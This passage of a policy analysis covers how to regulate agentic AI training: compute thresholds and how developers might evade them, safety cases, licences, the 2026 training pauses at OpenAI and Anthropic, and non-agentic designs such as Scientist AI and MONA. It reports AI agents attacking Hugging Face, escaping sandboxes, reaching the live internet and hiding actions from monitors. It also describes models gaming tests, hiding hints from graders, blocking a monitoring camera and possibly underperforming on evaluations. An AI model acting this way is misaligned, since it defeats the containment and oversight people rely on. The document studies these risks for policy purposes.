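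Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve, and most existing rules allow for this. The European Commission must adjust the EU AI Act's threshold when technology requires it, and a separate Commission document on the Act raises the possibility of additional thresholds. California must review SB 53's definitions annually, with the first review due by January 2027. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk.

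Lowering the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress would eventually affect ordinary researchers, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict research into more efficient training. To offset two years of sixfold annual progress, MIRI would have to cut its post-training limit from 10²³ to about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips, about the size of a well-funded university cluster, can perform 10²² FLOP in a week, so they would reach the reduced limit in two days.

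### Copying, splitting and planning at inference

Copying an existing agent is a cheaper way to stay under a threshold than developing better algorithms. Northfield, the invented developer, began by training its model on 200,000 rollouts from its previous agent. At 50,000 tokens each, the rollouts contain 10¹⁰ tokens. If both models use 100 billion active parameters, generating the rollouts takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²¹. The total of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP is a fiftieth of the compute in the worked example and is below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring.

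A copy trained on another agent's rollouts might perform worse than the original, but a large reduction in compute would justify some loss. The EU's counting method makes copying especially attractive because the developer counts the compute used to generate the rollouts but not the compute used to train the original agent. If the rollouts are public, the developer need not count the compute used to generate them either.

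A regulator could close this gap by making a copy inherit the agentic compute of the model it learned from. The Commission already has a similar rule for merged models, which requires a developer that combines the weights of several models to count the compute that trained each of them. A company copying a competitor's agent might not know how much compute went into it, but the regulator could assign a default figure, as the Commission does when a company modifies a model and cannot estimate the original's compute. This rule would be harsh on a student who trained a small model on a few published rollouts, so it should probably apply only above a minimum amount of copying.

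Splitting a run is easier to prevent. MIRI's limits apply to each run, so a developer could divide the worked example into five runs of 8 × 10²² FLOP, each under the post-training limit. All five would still need approval, and inspectors would presumably notice that each run continued the last. To avoid monitoring as well, the developer would need 40 runs.

The EU and California avoid this problem by adding up the training a model receives. The Commission considers everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run to be part of the same model, even after release. If a company builds several products on one pretrained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the reinforcement learning for all of them might count towards a single total. But the total can be lost when a model passes between companies. If five companies each added 8 × 10²² FLOP to the model in the example, none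 would come close to the EU's one-third threshold. A company that passes on a model should therefore include a record of the model's past agentic training.

A training threshold is harder to apply to planning at inference, when somebody uses the finished model. A scaffold can have the model draft several plans, try each in a copy of the workspace and continue with the best. With eight attempts per task, it uses eight times the compute but adds nothing to the training total. Ten million uses of 50,000 tokens each would take 10²³ FLOP, as much as generating the rollouts in the example. The computation is the same, but generating the rollouts counts as training because the developer then updates the model.

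Users pay for this planning every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. That limits how far planning can replace training, but the limit may not last because, as Epoch AI points out, the cost of reaching a given level of capability at inference falls rapidly. If an agent becomes dangerous mainly because of how much planning its user pays for, a rule on deployment can address the danger better than a rule on training.

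### MIRI's argument for low thresholds

MIRI's limits are far below today's frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as the treaty would allow for any training run. MIRI's main argument for such low limits is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligent system or an automated AI researcher. It does not claim that models like DeepSeek-R1 pose the danger it is worried about.

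Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its training compute, are not enough to set a compute threshold. They predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, which doesn't directly show what the model can do. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

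MIRI is also cautious because current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It adds that the treaty might take a year or two to negotiate, and by then a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that would need further study.

The most direct replies to MIRI's choice of numbers come from readers of its explanation, not from published critiques. One reader who wants the proposal to succeed warned that policymakers may dismiss it because models at 10²⁴ FLOP don't count as frontier models under current law. The reader also suspected that the EU and California had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, without a safety analysis, and MIRI shared that suspicion in its reply. If it is correct, the higher EU and California thresholds are not evidence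 that 10²⁴ is too low.

Another reader thought MIRI should start from what governments can enforce. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could train it in 27 hours. Inspectors could not prevent that, so the plan should not depend on preventing it. MIRI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000 chips, but it decided not to give enforcement much weight.

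MIRI's argument from uncertainty is strong if the danger is human extinction and a prohibition would sacrifice little, but the second condition is doubtful. MIRI says that a threshold set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused, and its limit on post-training would stop even a run costing at most a few million dollars. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI does could accept everything it says about the uncertainty and still conclude that the limit is too low for a ban but about right for a reporting requirement, so governments should monitor these runs without banning them.

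### Alternatives to counting compute

A government could limit the share of a model's compute that goes to reinforcement learning. This would address agency more directly than a threshold on total compute would, but it would reward developers for making their models larger and would be loosest for the most capable models. The worked example would meet a 10% limit, because reinforcement learning makes up 6% of its total compute. With a smaller pretraining run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount of reinforcement learning would make up 25% and exceed the limit. A developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining could add 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, almost 28 times as much as in the example.

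A limit on episode length would stop developers from training a model on very long tasks. Like the working definition, it would have to count a task split into parts as a single task. A length limit also doesn't account for scale, since it treats ten rollouts the same as ten million.

A compute limit already discourages long rollouts somewhat. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1.25 × 10¹¹ tokens of reinforcement learning. That is enough for 2.5 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens, or 125,000 rollouts of a million tokens. To run more rollouts of either length, the developer would have to use a smaller model. A model with a tenth of the active parameters could train on ten times as many tokens under the same limit, so the main result of such a rule might be small models trained extensively on long tasks.

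The trigger could instead be the model's measured horizon. Testers would give the model tasks of different lengths, measured in the time a skilled person needs, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Heavier duties would begin when that length passed, say, 40 hours. This is the most attractive alternative in principle because it directly measures the capability the rule is meant to address. It would cover a copy of a capable agent even if training the copy took little compute, and the threshold would not need adjusting for algorithmic progress.

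Long horizons are difficult to measure, as METR, which runs these tests, has reported. To measure a 40-hour horizon, testers need tasks that take longer than 40 hours. If a model completes most of the tasks, testers learn only that its horizon is longer than they can measure. New tasks are expensive because skilled people have to complete them first to establish how long they take. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks of about 40 hours would take about 6,000 hours of expert work. Developers may then train on similar tasks, so testers would have to keep replacing the test tasks.

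The result also depends on the scaffold and on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that recognises the test could deliberately underperform. As with a probe, regulators cannot use this trigger to decide whether a planned run needs approval. A horizon trigger does badly on three criteria that California's officials have to consider when they review SB 53's definitions: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

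### A workable threshold

Compute is still the best initial trigger, provided that the regulator counts agentic training separately from pretraining. The count should include the compute used for all rollouts, including those the developer did not train on, and for any model that graded them. It should accumulate over the life of the model, stay with the model when it moves to another company, and include compute inherited from any agents the model copied. Developers could leave out reinforcement learning for mathematics and chat, but they would have to record how they divided the total, because otherwise a company near the threshold could relabel its coding tasks as mathematics.

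A low threshold, such as 10²³ FLOP, could trigger the disclosure form, and a much higher one, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, could trigger the more expensive duties. On Epoch's assumptions, agentic training at 10²³ FLOP costs roughly $0.2 million to $1.7 million in chip time, and a company that can spend that much can afford to fill in a form. Training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs a hundred times as much, so the expensive duties would fall on a small number of large developers. Northfield's run, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed both thresholds, while the worked example would exceed only the lower one.

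These figures reflect what developers can afford, not how much compute is dangerous, which nobody knows. They would need review at least once a year, because if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, an agent that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year from now. Between reviews, the regulator needs a way to catch capable agents that fall below the higher threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is under the compute threshold. For agents, a measured horizon would be good grounds for designation, because an imprecise result matters less when it prompts a closer look at one model than when it determines every developer's duties.

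## Making agentic training wait for safety evidence

Above the higher compute threshold, a developer could have to wait until it has shown that a training run is acceptably safe. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of such a duty. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until protections Y are in place. Most such commitments were voluntary at the time, though regulators could in principle enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their training in 2026, so there is now some experience with such delays.

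### Four ways to make a run wait

| Instrument | Who decides | On what evidence | What starts or restarts training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a run | The developer | Its own plan for the run | The notice period ends |
| Reviewed safety case | A reviewer inside or outside the company | A structured argument, with test results | The reviewer accepts the case for the next stage |
| Licence | The government | Whatever the law requires, plus inspections | The government grants or restores the licence |
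| Pause after an incident | The developer, or the law if it names the trigger | The cause of the incident and tests of the repair | Someone confirms that the repair works |

A notice requirement adds a waiting period to disclosure. Northfield would file its plan, say, 30 days before training starts, and could then begin even if the regulator objected. Officials would have time to ask why the research tasks need an outside connection, and Northfield might remove the connection to avoid trouble later.

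A safety case requires the developer to justify a training run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both deployment and development, including training and fine-tuning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the traditional version, long used in safety-critical industries, as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That version doesn't fit training well because the system changes with every update, so evidence about Northfield's agent in week one is weak evidence about the agent in week six.

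Reviews therefore have to recur during the run. Northfield's run takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a review before each 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would mean four reviews. Each time, Northfield would have to support a claim such as "the agent cannot cause serious harm outside its workspace before the next review". This is easier to support than a claim that the finished agent is safe for every customer, although Northfield would still have to explain the download filter.

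A licensing rule makes a training run illegal without the government's consent. MIRI's draft treaty would require this kind of approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. OpenAI has opposed giving an agency such a veto even over release. Under the company's June proposal, CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones but could not "approve or block deployments". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, covers the proposal in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy commentator, who worries that testing could still become a permit system if the government classifies the process.

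A pause after an incident doesn't require anyone to predict the danger. The law would list events that require a developer to stop a training run, such as an agent reaching the live internet. Northfield chose to stop for two days when its agent reached an outside server. A binding rule would have required it to stop and had someone else decide whether two days was enough.

The rule's effect depends heavily on which events count as incidents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues that an attempt should count even if the developer's controls blocked it. Counting blocked attempts would reveal problems earlier, but it would also give developers a reason not to look for them, so the rule would need to require monitoring too.

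### The pauses of 2026

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
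| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new advanced models | Six weeks, reported by 1 December |

OpenAI's August pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the two weeks to harden its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It held back the largest run while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)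 reports that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI also introduced a procedure for stopping individual runs. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more steps in that hour.

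The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and concluded it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, since a capable agent may be able to exploit a more difficult route.

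OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

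Anthropic's August suspension directly affected agentic training, but its later six-week delay affected the models that such training would start from. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, cites Anthropic's statement that it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents. If so, a developer can slow down without an accident prompting it, though the reason matters and the report does not give it.

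### What OpenAI would put in a safety case

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and gives initial guidelines for one. The table combines the main points of Mowshowitz's outline and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

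| Part of the case | What the developer would show |
|---|---|
| Environments and graders | People and AI agents have reviewed the training data, and graders penalise cheating |
| Behaviour | The model passes alignment tests, including worst-case tests and checks on whether it recognises a test |
| Written reasoning | Automated graders cannot see it |
| Containment | Saved versions of the model in training have attacked the sandboxes, and the developer has closed the gaps they found |
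| Monitoring | A live system can alert a person and pause the run automatically, and nobody can alter the records |
| Approval | Staff have put dissenting views on record, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist have signed off |
| Response to incidents | The developer can roll the model back, and it investigates causes and publishes what it finds |

Northfield would have had to change its training run to complete this case. It kept its graders away from the content of the model's reasoning, but its agent cheated on research tasks until week three and escaped through the filter.

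The developer makes most of the judgements. It writes the safety case, decides which test results would block a run, and has its own executives give approval. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so other rules govern the model's internal use after training.

Those other rules rely on insiders too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with critical capabilities needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has dissolved its preparedness team, the third safety unit it has disbanded. Mowshowitz would give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto over training as well. He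 doubts that meeting every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI's statements don't make clear how established the practice is. On 14 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company already wrote safety cases before runs it expected to increase capabilities significantly, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Within a week, the company had to pause again. Two weeks after Altman's statement, it called safety cases an aspiration, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. That document also commits the company to a safety review between research, internal deployment and release, and to frontier training without live internet access. None of these statements establishes whether the run that went wrong in September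 had a safety case.

OpenAI's promises about training may also fall outside existing law. California can fine developers for breaking their own published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk processes to models in external use and, in some cases, internal use. OpenAI published its training guidelines separately, so California probably could not fine it for ignoring them. OpenAI could easily make the guidelines enforceable by moving them into the framework.

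### Pledges, evaluators and bills

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its stated reasoning concerned the case where one developer pauses to put safety measures in place and others do not.

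The revised policy relies on regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto major advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy also lists measures that Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt but does not commit to adopting alone. Six months later Anthropic suspended some of its training without having pledged to do so. A pledge would not have guaranteed a pause, since a company can evidently drop one before it has to keep it.

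In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the industry's pace. His plan included independent evaluators with access to companies' systems, common safety standards and closer international cooperation. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access.

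OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Their work includes assessing the claim that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI still makes any decision about a run, though the evaluators can inform it.

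OpenAI presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord sets out four layers of oversight and relies on self-regulation, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no regulator could use it to stop a training run.

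OpenAI went further on 30 November with a proposal that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

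OpenAI proposes to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This measure is poorly suited to agentic training. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Agentic training could presumably make a model much better at eight-hour tasks without improving its perplexity, so the limits would also need a measure of what agents can do.

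Congress had not enacted a federal AI framework by September and was due to adjourn in December, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI asked it to act before then. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the company's requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. Requiring evaluation before deployment would delay a model's release, but its training would already be finished.

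A bill that senators were drafting in September might apply earlier in development. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes a duty on developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and a requirement to submit to federal assessments. Since training largely determines how an agent behaves, a court could read the design duty as covering training. But a developer could start a training run and argue about the duty afterwards. The transparency rules and audits in the draft Great American AI Act would not clearly require developers to delay a run either.

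Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. Mowshowitz isn't sure the case has merit, and some commentators expect it to fail on free-speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies covering the entire industry. If the court granted the request, a judge would decide when training could restart and would have no technical standard to apply.

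### What voluntary pauses can and cannot show

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt frontier training. OpenAI stopped selected runs, kept others going and restarted within weeks. It also turned "safe enough to continue" into tasks that engineers could complete, such as cutting off internet access and testing the sandboxes by attacking them. A rule requiring the same steps would be possible to follow.

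OpenAI's experience gives less support for letting developers decide when to restart training. The company resumed its large run on 28 August, and about three weeks later another model got onto the internet. The August repairs may not have covered the service that failed in September, but in that case the company had judged its systems ready without checking enough of them.

The cost of waiting remains unclear. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but that is a separate expense. OpenAI also moved much of the computing freed from Astra to other work, so the number of idle chips would be a poor measure of the loss.

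The extra compute needed for monitoring is easier to quantify. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though this varies widely. In the earlier worked example, generating the rollouts took 10²³ FLOP, so monitoring them would add 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 5% of the whole run. That seems manageable for a developer above the higher threshold. Reaching the market after a competitor could cost the developer much more, but pauses of 11 and 14 days are too short for anyone to measure that loss.

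The pauses also provide little evidence of how rivals would respond. OpenAI complained that it had stopped without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic said its six-week delay was not a reaction to incidents, so the delay does not show that it was matching OpenAI's restraint.

A binding rule would apply to developers that disagree with it, and there is no evidence yet about how they would behave. In 2026 each company chose when to stop, which work to stop and what counted as a repair. A developer ordered to stop might dispute that an incident had occurred, challenge the order in court or train somewhere else. It might also have to wait for months, which no company did in 2026.

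### Objections and replies

OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Feakins and colleagues call the debate about such cases "nascent". A regulator could therefore unknowingly approve a weak case or reject a good one.

One reply is to develop the standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's view that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", and Altman wants laboratories to agree on how to test safety cases by attacking them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety staff, argues that the industry should rely on experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety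 employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his criticism that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge.

A regulator can act before the whole standard is ready, because some claims are much easier to test than others. Nobody can yet prove that an agent has the goals its developer intended, but testers can check its containment by trying to get it out of its workspace. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that reinforcement learning should proceed only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in giving one is the laboratory's problem. An absolute guarantee is too much to ask, since even a well-tested sandbox may have an unknown flaw. Still, the first mandatory safety cases could concentrate on containment and monitoring, and add claims about the model's goals as methods for testing them improve.

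The objection about competition is strongest when one developer acts alone. It was part of Anthropic's reasoning in February, and OpenAI now cites what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards. Both arguments support a rule that binds every large developer, but such a rule would not solve the problem of rivals abroad, for which Altman says companies would need the government's help. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for this training, rejects pacing altogether. He calls Amodei's concerns a "distraction", points to existing civil and criminal liability, and says that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

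Fist and colleagues suggest that when a threshold is crossed, the government could take the milder step of giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI. OpenAI's reallocation of computing in August suggests that a laboratory could do this quickly. AI Central raises a different worry about competition, that large laboratories can afford audits and legal teams while smaller developers cannot. The higher compute threshold would exempt most smaller developers, although the costs would still be harder for a less wealthy company above it to bear than for OpenAI.

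Regulators' lack of expertise is most serious for licences. An official who cannot judge the evidence may approve or block everything, and Fist and colleagues warn that a badly designed regulator could concentrate power in a few companies. A pause after an incident requires less expertise, because an inspector can usually tell from the logs whether an agent left its workspace. For safety cases, the government could rely on evaluators like the four at OpenAI, provided that they report to the regulator as well as to the company. Mandatory pauses and outside review of containment are therefore feasible sooner than licences, which should wait until an agency has staff who can judge an application.

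## Favouring systems that are not agents

Disclosure rules, compute thresholds and safety cases apply to developers that have already decided to train agents. A government could also try to influence that decision by making it cheaper or more profitable to build systems that only predict and explain. Such a policy would work only if someone can build a non-agentic system that does enough of what people want from agents.

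*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, the most developed candidate for a system that is not an agent. Yoshua Bengio and Michael Cohen had earlier helped to propose the ban on long-term planning agents, and Scientist AI is one system developers could build instead.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI would combine a world model with an inference machine. The world model would generate theories, which are sets of statements about what causes what, and give each theory a weight. The inference machine would use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

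A theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its starting weight. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a software update will interrupt payments. One theory is that busy days caused past interruptions, and another is that updates did. If the busy-days theory is three bits shorter, it starts with eight times the weight. If the bank's logs are twice as likely under the updates theory, the ratio falls to four to one, so the busy-days theory ends with 80% of the weight and the updates theory with 20%.

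Now suppose the chance of an interruption after this update is 1% under the busy-days theory and 50% under the updates theory. The inference machine averages the two:

P(interruption) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%, and the bank might install the update without checking further. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training often causes this overconfidence, because a model that commits to one explanation scores just as well as one that keeps several.

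Real questions involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, using networks much smaller than today's frontier models. It is unclear whether the methods work at a larger scale.

Scientist AI would also treat text differently from how a chatbot does. If a supplier claims on its website that an update is safe, the system would record that the supplier made the claim and separately estimate whether it is true. A model trained to imitate text instead learns what suppliers tend to write.

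### Which parts of agency it removes

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes in the world to others). They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances beyond reporting probabilities. Their argument implies that removing the goals should be enough, but they also limit affordances in case goals appear anyway.

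Several features are meant to prevent the system from developing goals. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it answers. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. After perfect training, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Questions with impossible premises are an exception. Any probability is consistent with them, so the system should refuse to answer.

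Training is never perfect, so the claim that these systems will have no goals is a prediction about what training will produce. As with agents, a description of the training objective would not show regulators what the model learned. The prediction is more plausible for these systems because nothing in their training rewards long plans, but the 2025 paper calls for more research on how agency might emerge.

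### What LawZero has demonstrated

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its main result so far is a mathematical argument meant to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm because of hidden goals (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*).

The argument relies on consequence invariance, which means that training never favours one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. On this argument, serious harm would take many false answers that all push in the same direction, and training does not reward the predictor for coordinating them. For example, if a disaster required 40 wrong answers, and each independently had an even chance of erring in the dangerous direction, the chance that all 40 did so would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or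 about one in a trillion.

The weak point of this example is its assumption that the answers are independent. One learned habit, such as understating the risks of AI, could distort all 40 at once. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training does not concentrate on them by accident. These assumptions are reasonable, but they need testing on a real system.

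The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built with the predictor. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to check them.

LawZero's published experimental work is further from the goal. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured a study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's activations while it processed a sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the study did not test Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How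 to keep AI in check?*, which is favourable to the project, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

LawZero is also very small. Be Giant puts its initial funding at $40 million and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* at $30 million, perhaps because one figure is in Canadian dollars. Either sum is about 0.2% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. The lack of a prototype is therefore only weak evidence that the design cannot work, but it means no government can buy such a system yet.

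### Limiting agency within training

Developers could adopt some safer methods without giving up agents. Bengio and colleagues mention narrow agents, which lack the knowledge to escape control, and agents that can plan only a short way ahead. Researchers have tried two ways of limiting planning through the reward.

The stricter version is Cohen's agent in a sealed room, which values only the reward it can earn before the door opens. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that an idealised agent of this kind would eventually have no incentive to seek power outside the room. The proof assumes that theories in which outside events affect the reward take more memory to compute, which leads the agent to discount them. It also assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, and nobody has built anything close to that. The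 design might suit a mathematician who wants help with a proof, but an agent confined to a room cannot run a company's software.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is closer to current practice. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in a paper of the same name. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it was a good step:

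Ordinary credit at step t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

MONA credit at step t = r_t + approval_t

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Suppose a program passes careful tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Trivial tests then earn an average reward of 1, against 0.6 for careful ones. If an overseer scores careful tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.1, MONA favours careful tests, because the later reward no longer counts towards the choice of tests.

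In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made decisions from the summaries. A biased grader rewarded decisions that depended on nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to hide hints about nationality in the summaries. In a simple grid game, an ordinary agent learned to block the camera that was monitoring it. MONA prevented the cheating in all three experiments without the overseer having to recognise it. But the tasks were short and artificial, and the language models took only two steps per task.

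Developers who use MONA give up some performance, because a model cannot learn a clever strategy unless the overseer sees its value in advance. The overseer must also judge every step. If each of Northfield's 400,000 rollouts had 200 steps, that would mean 80 million judgements. At a minute each, these would take people more than 600 working years, so Northfield would need an AI overseer, which might have blind spots of its own.

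A model trained with MONA is still an agent, and the working definition would cover it because approval for each step is a reward for progress. But a regulator could accept MONA as part of a safety case, or require fewer reviews during a run that uses it. That would encourage developers to try MONA on long tasks, where evidence is most needed.

### How policy could favour non-agentic systems

| Policy | Who pays | Effect on agentic training |
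|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Taxpayers | None directly |
| Public computing | Taxpayers | None directly |
| Lighter duties for non-agentic systems | Nobody directly | Makes it relatively more expensive |
| Charge on agentic training | Developers of agents | Makes it more expensive |
| Non-agentic requirement for named uses | Organisations in those fields | Removes part of the market |

Research grants suit the present stage because the main uncertainties are scientific. A grant could pay for the experiments that LawZero proposes, or for a rival team to look for hidden goals in a small predictor. Failure would also be useful, because governments would then know not to rely on this alternative to agents.

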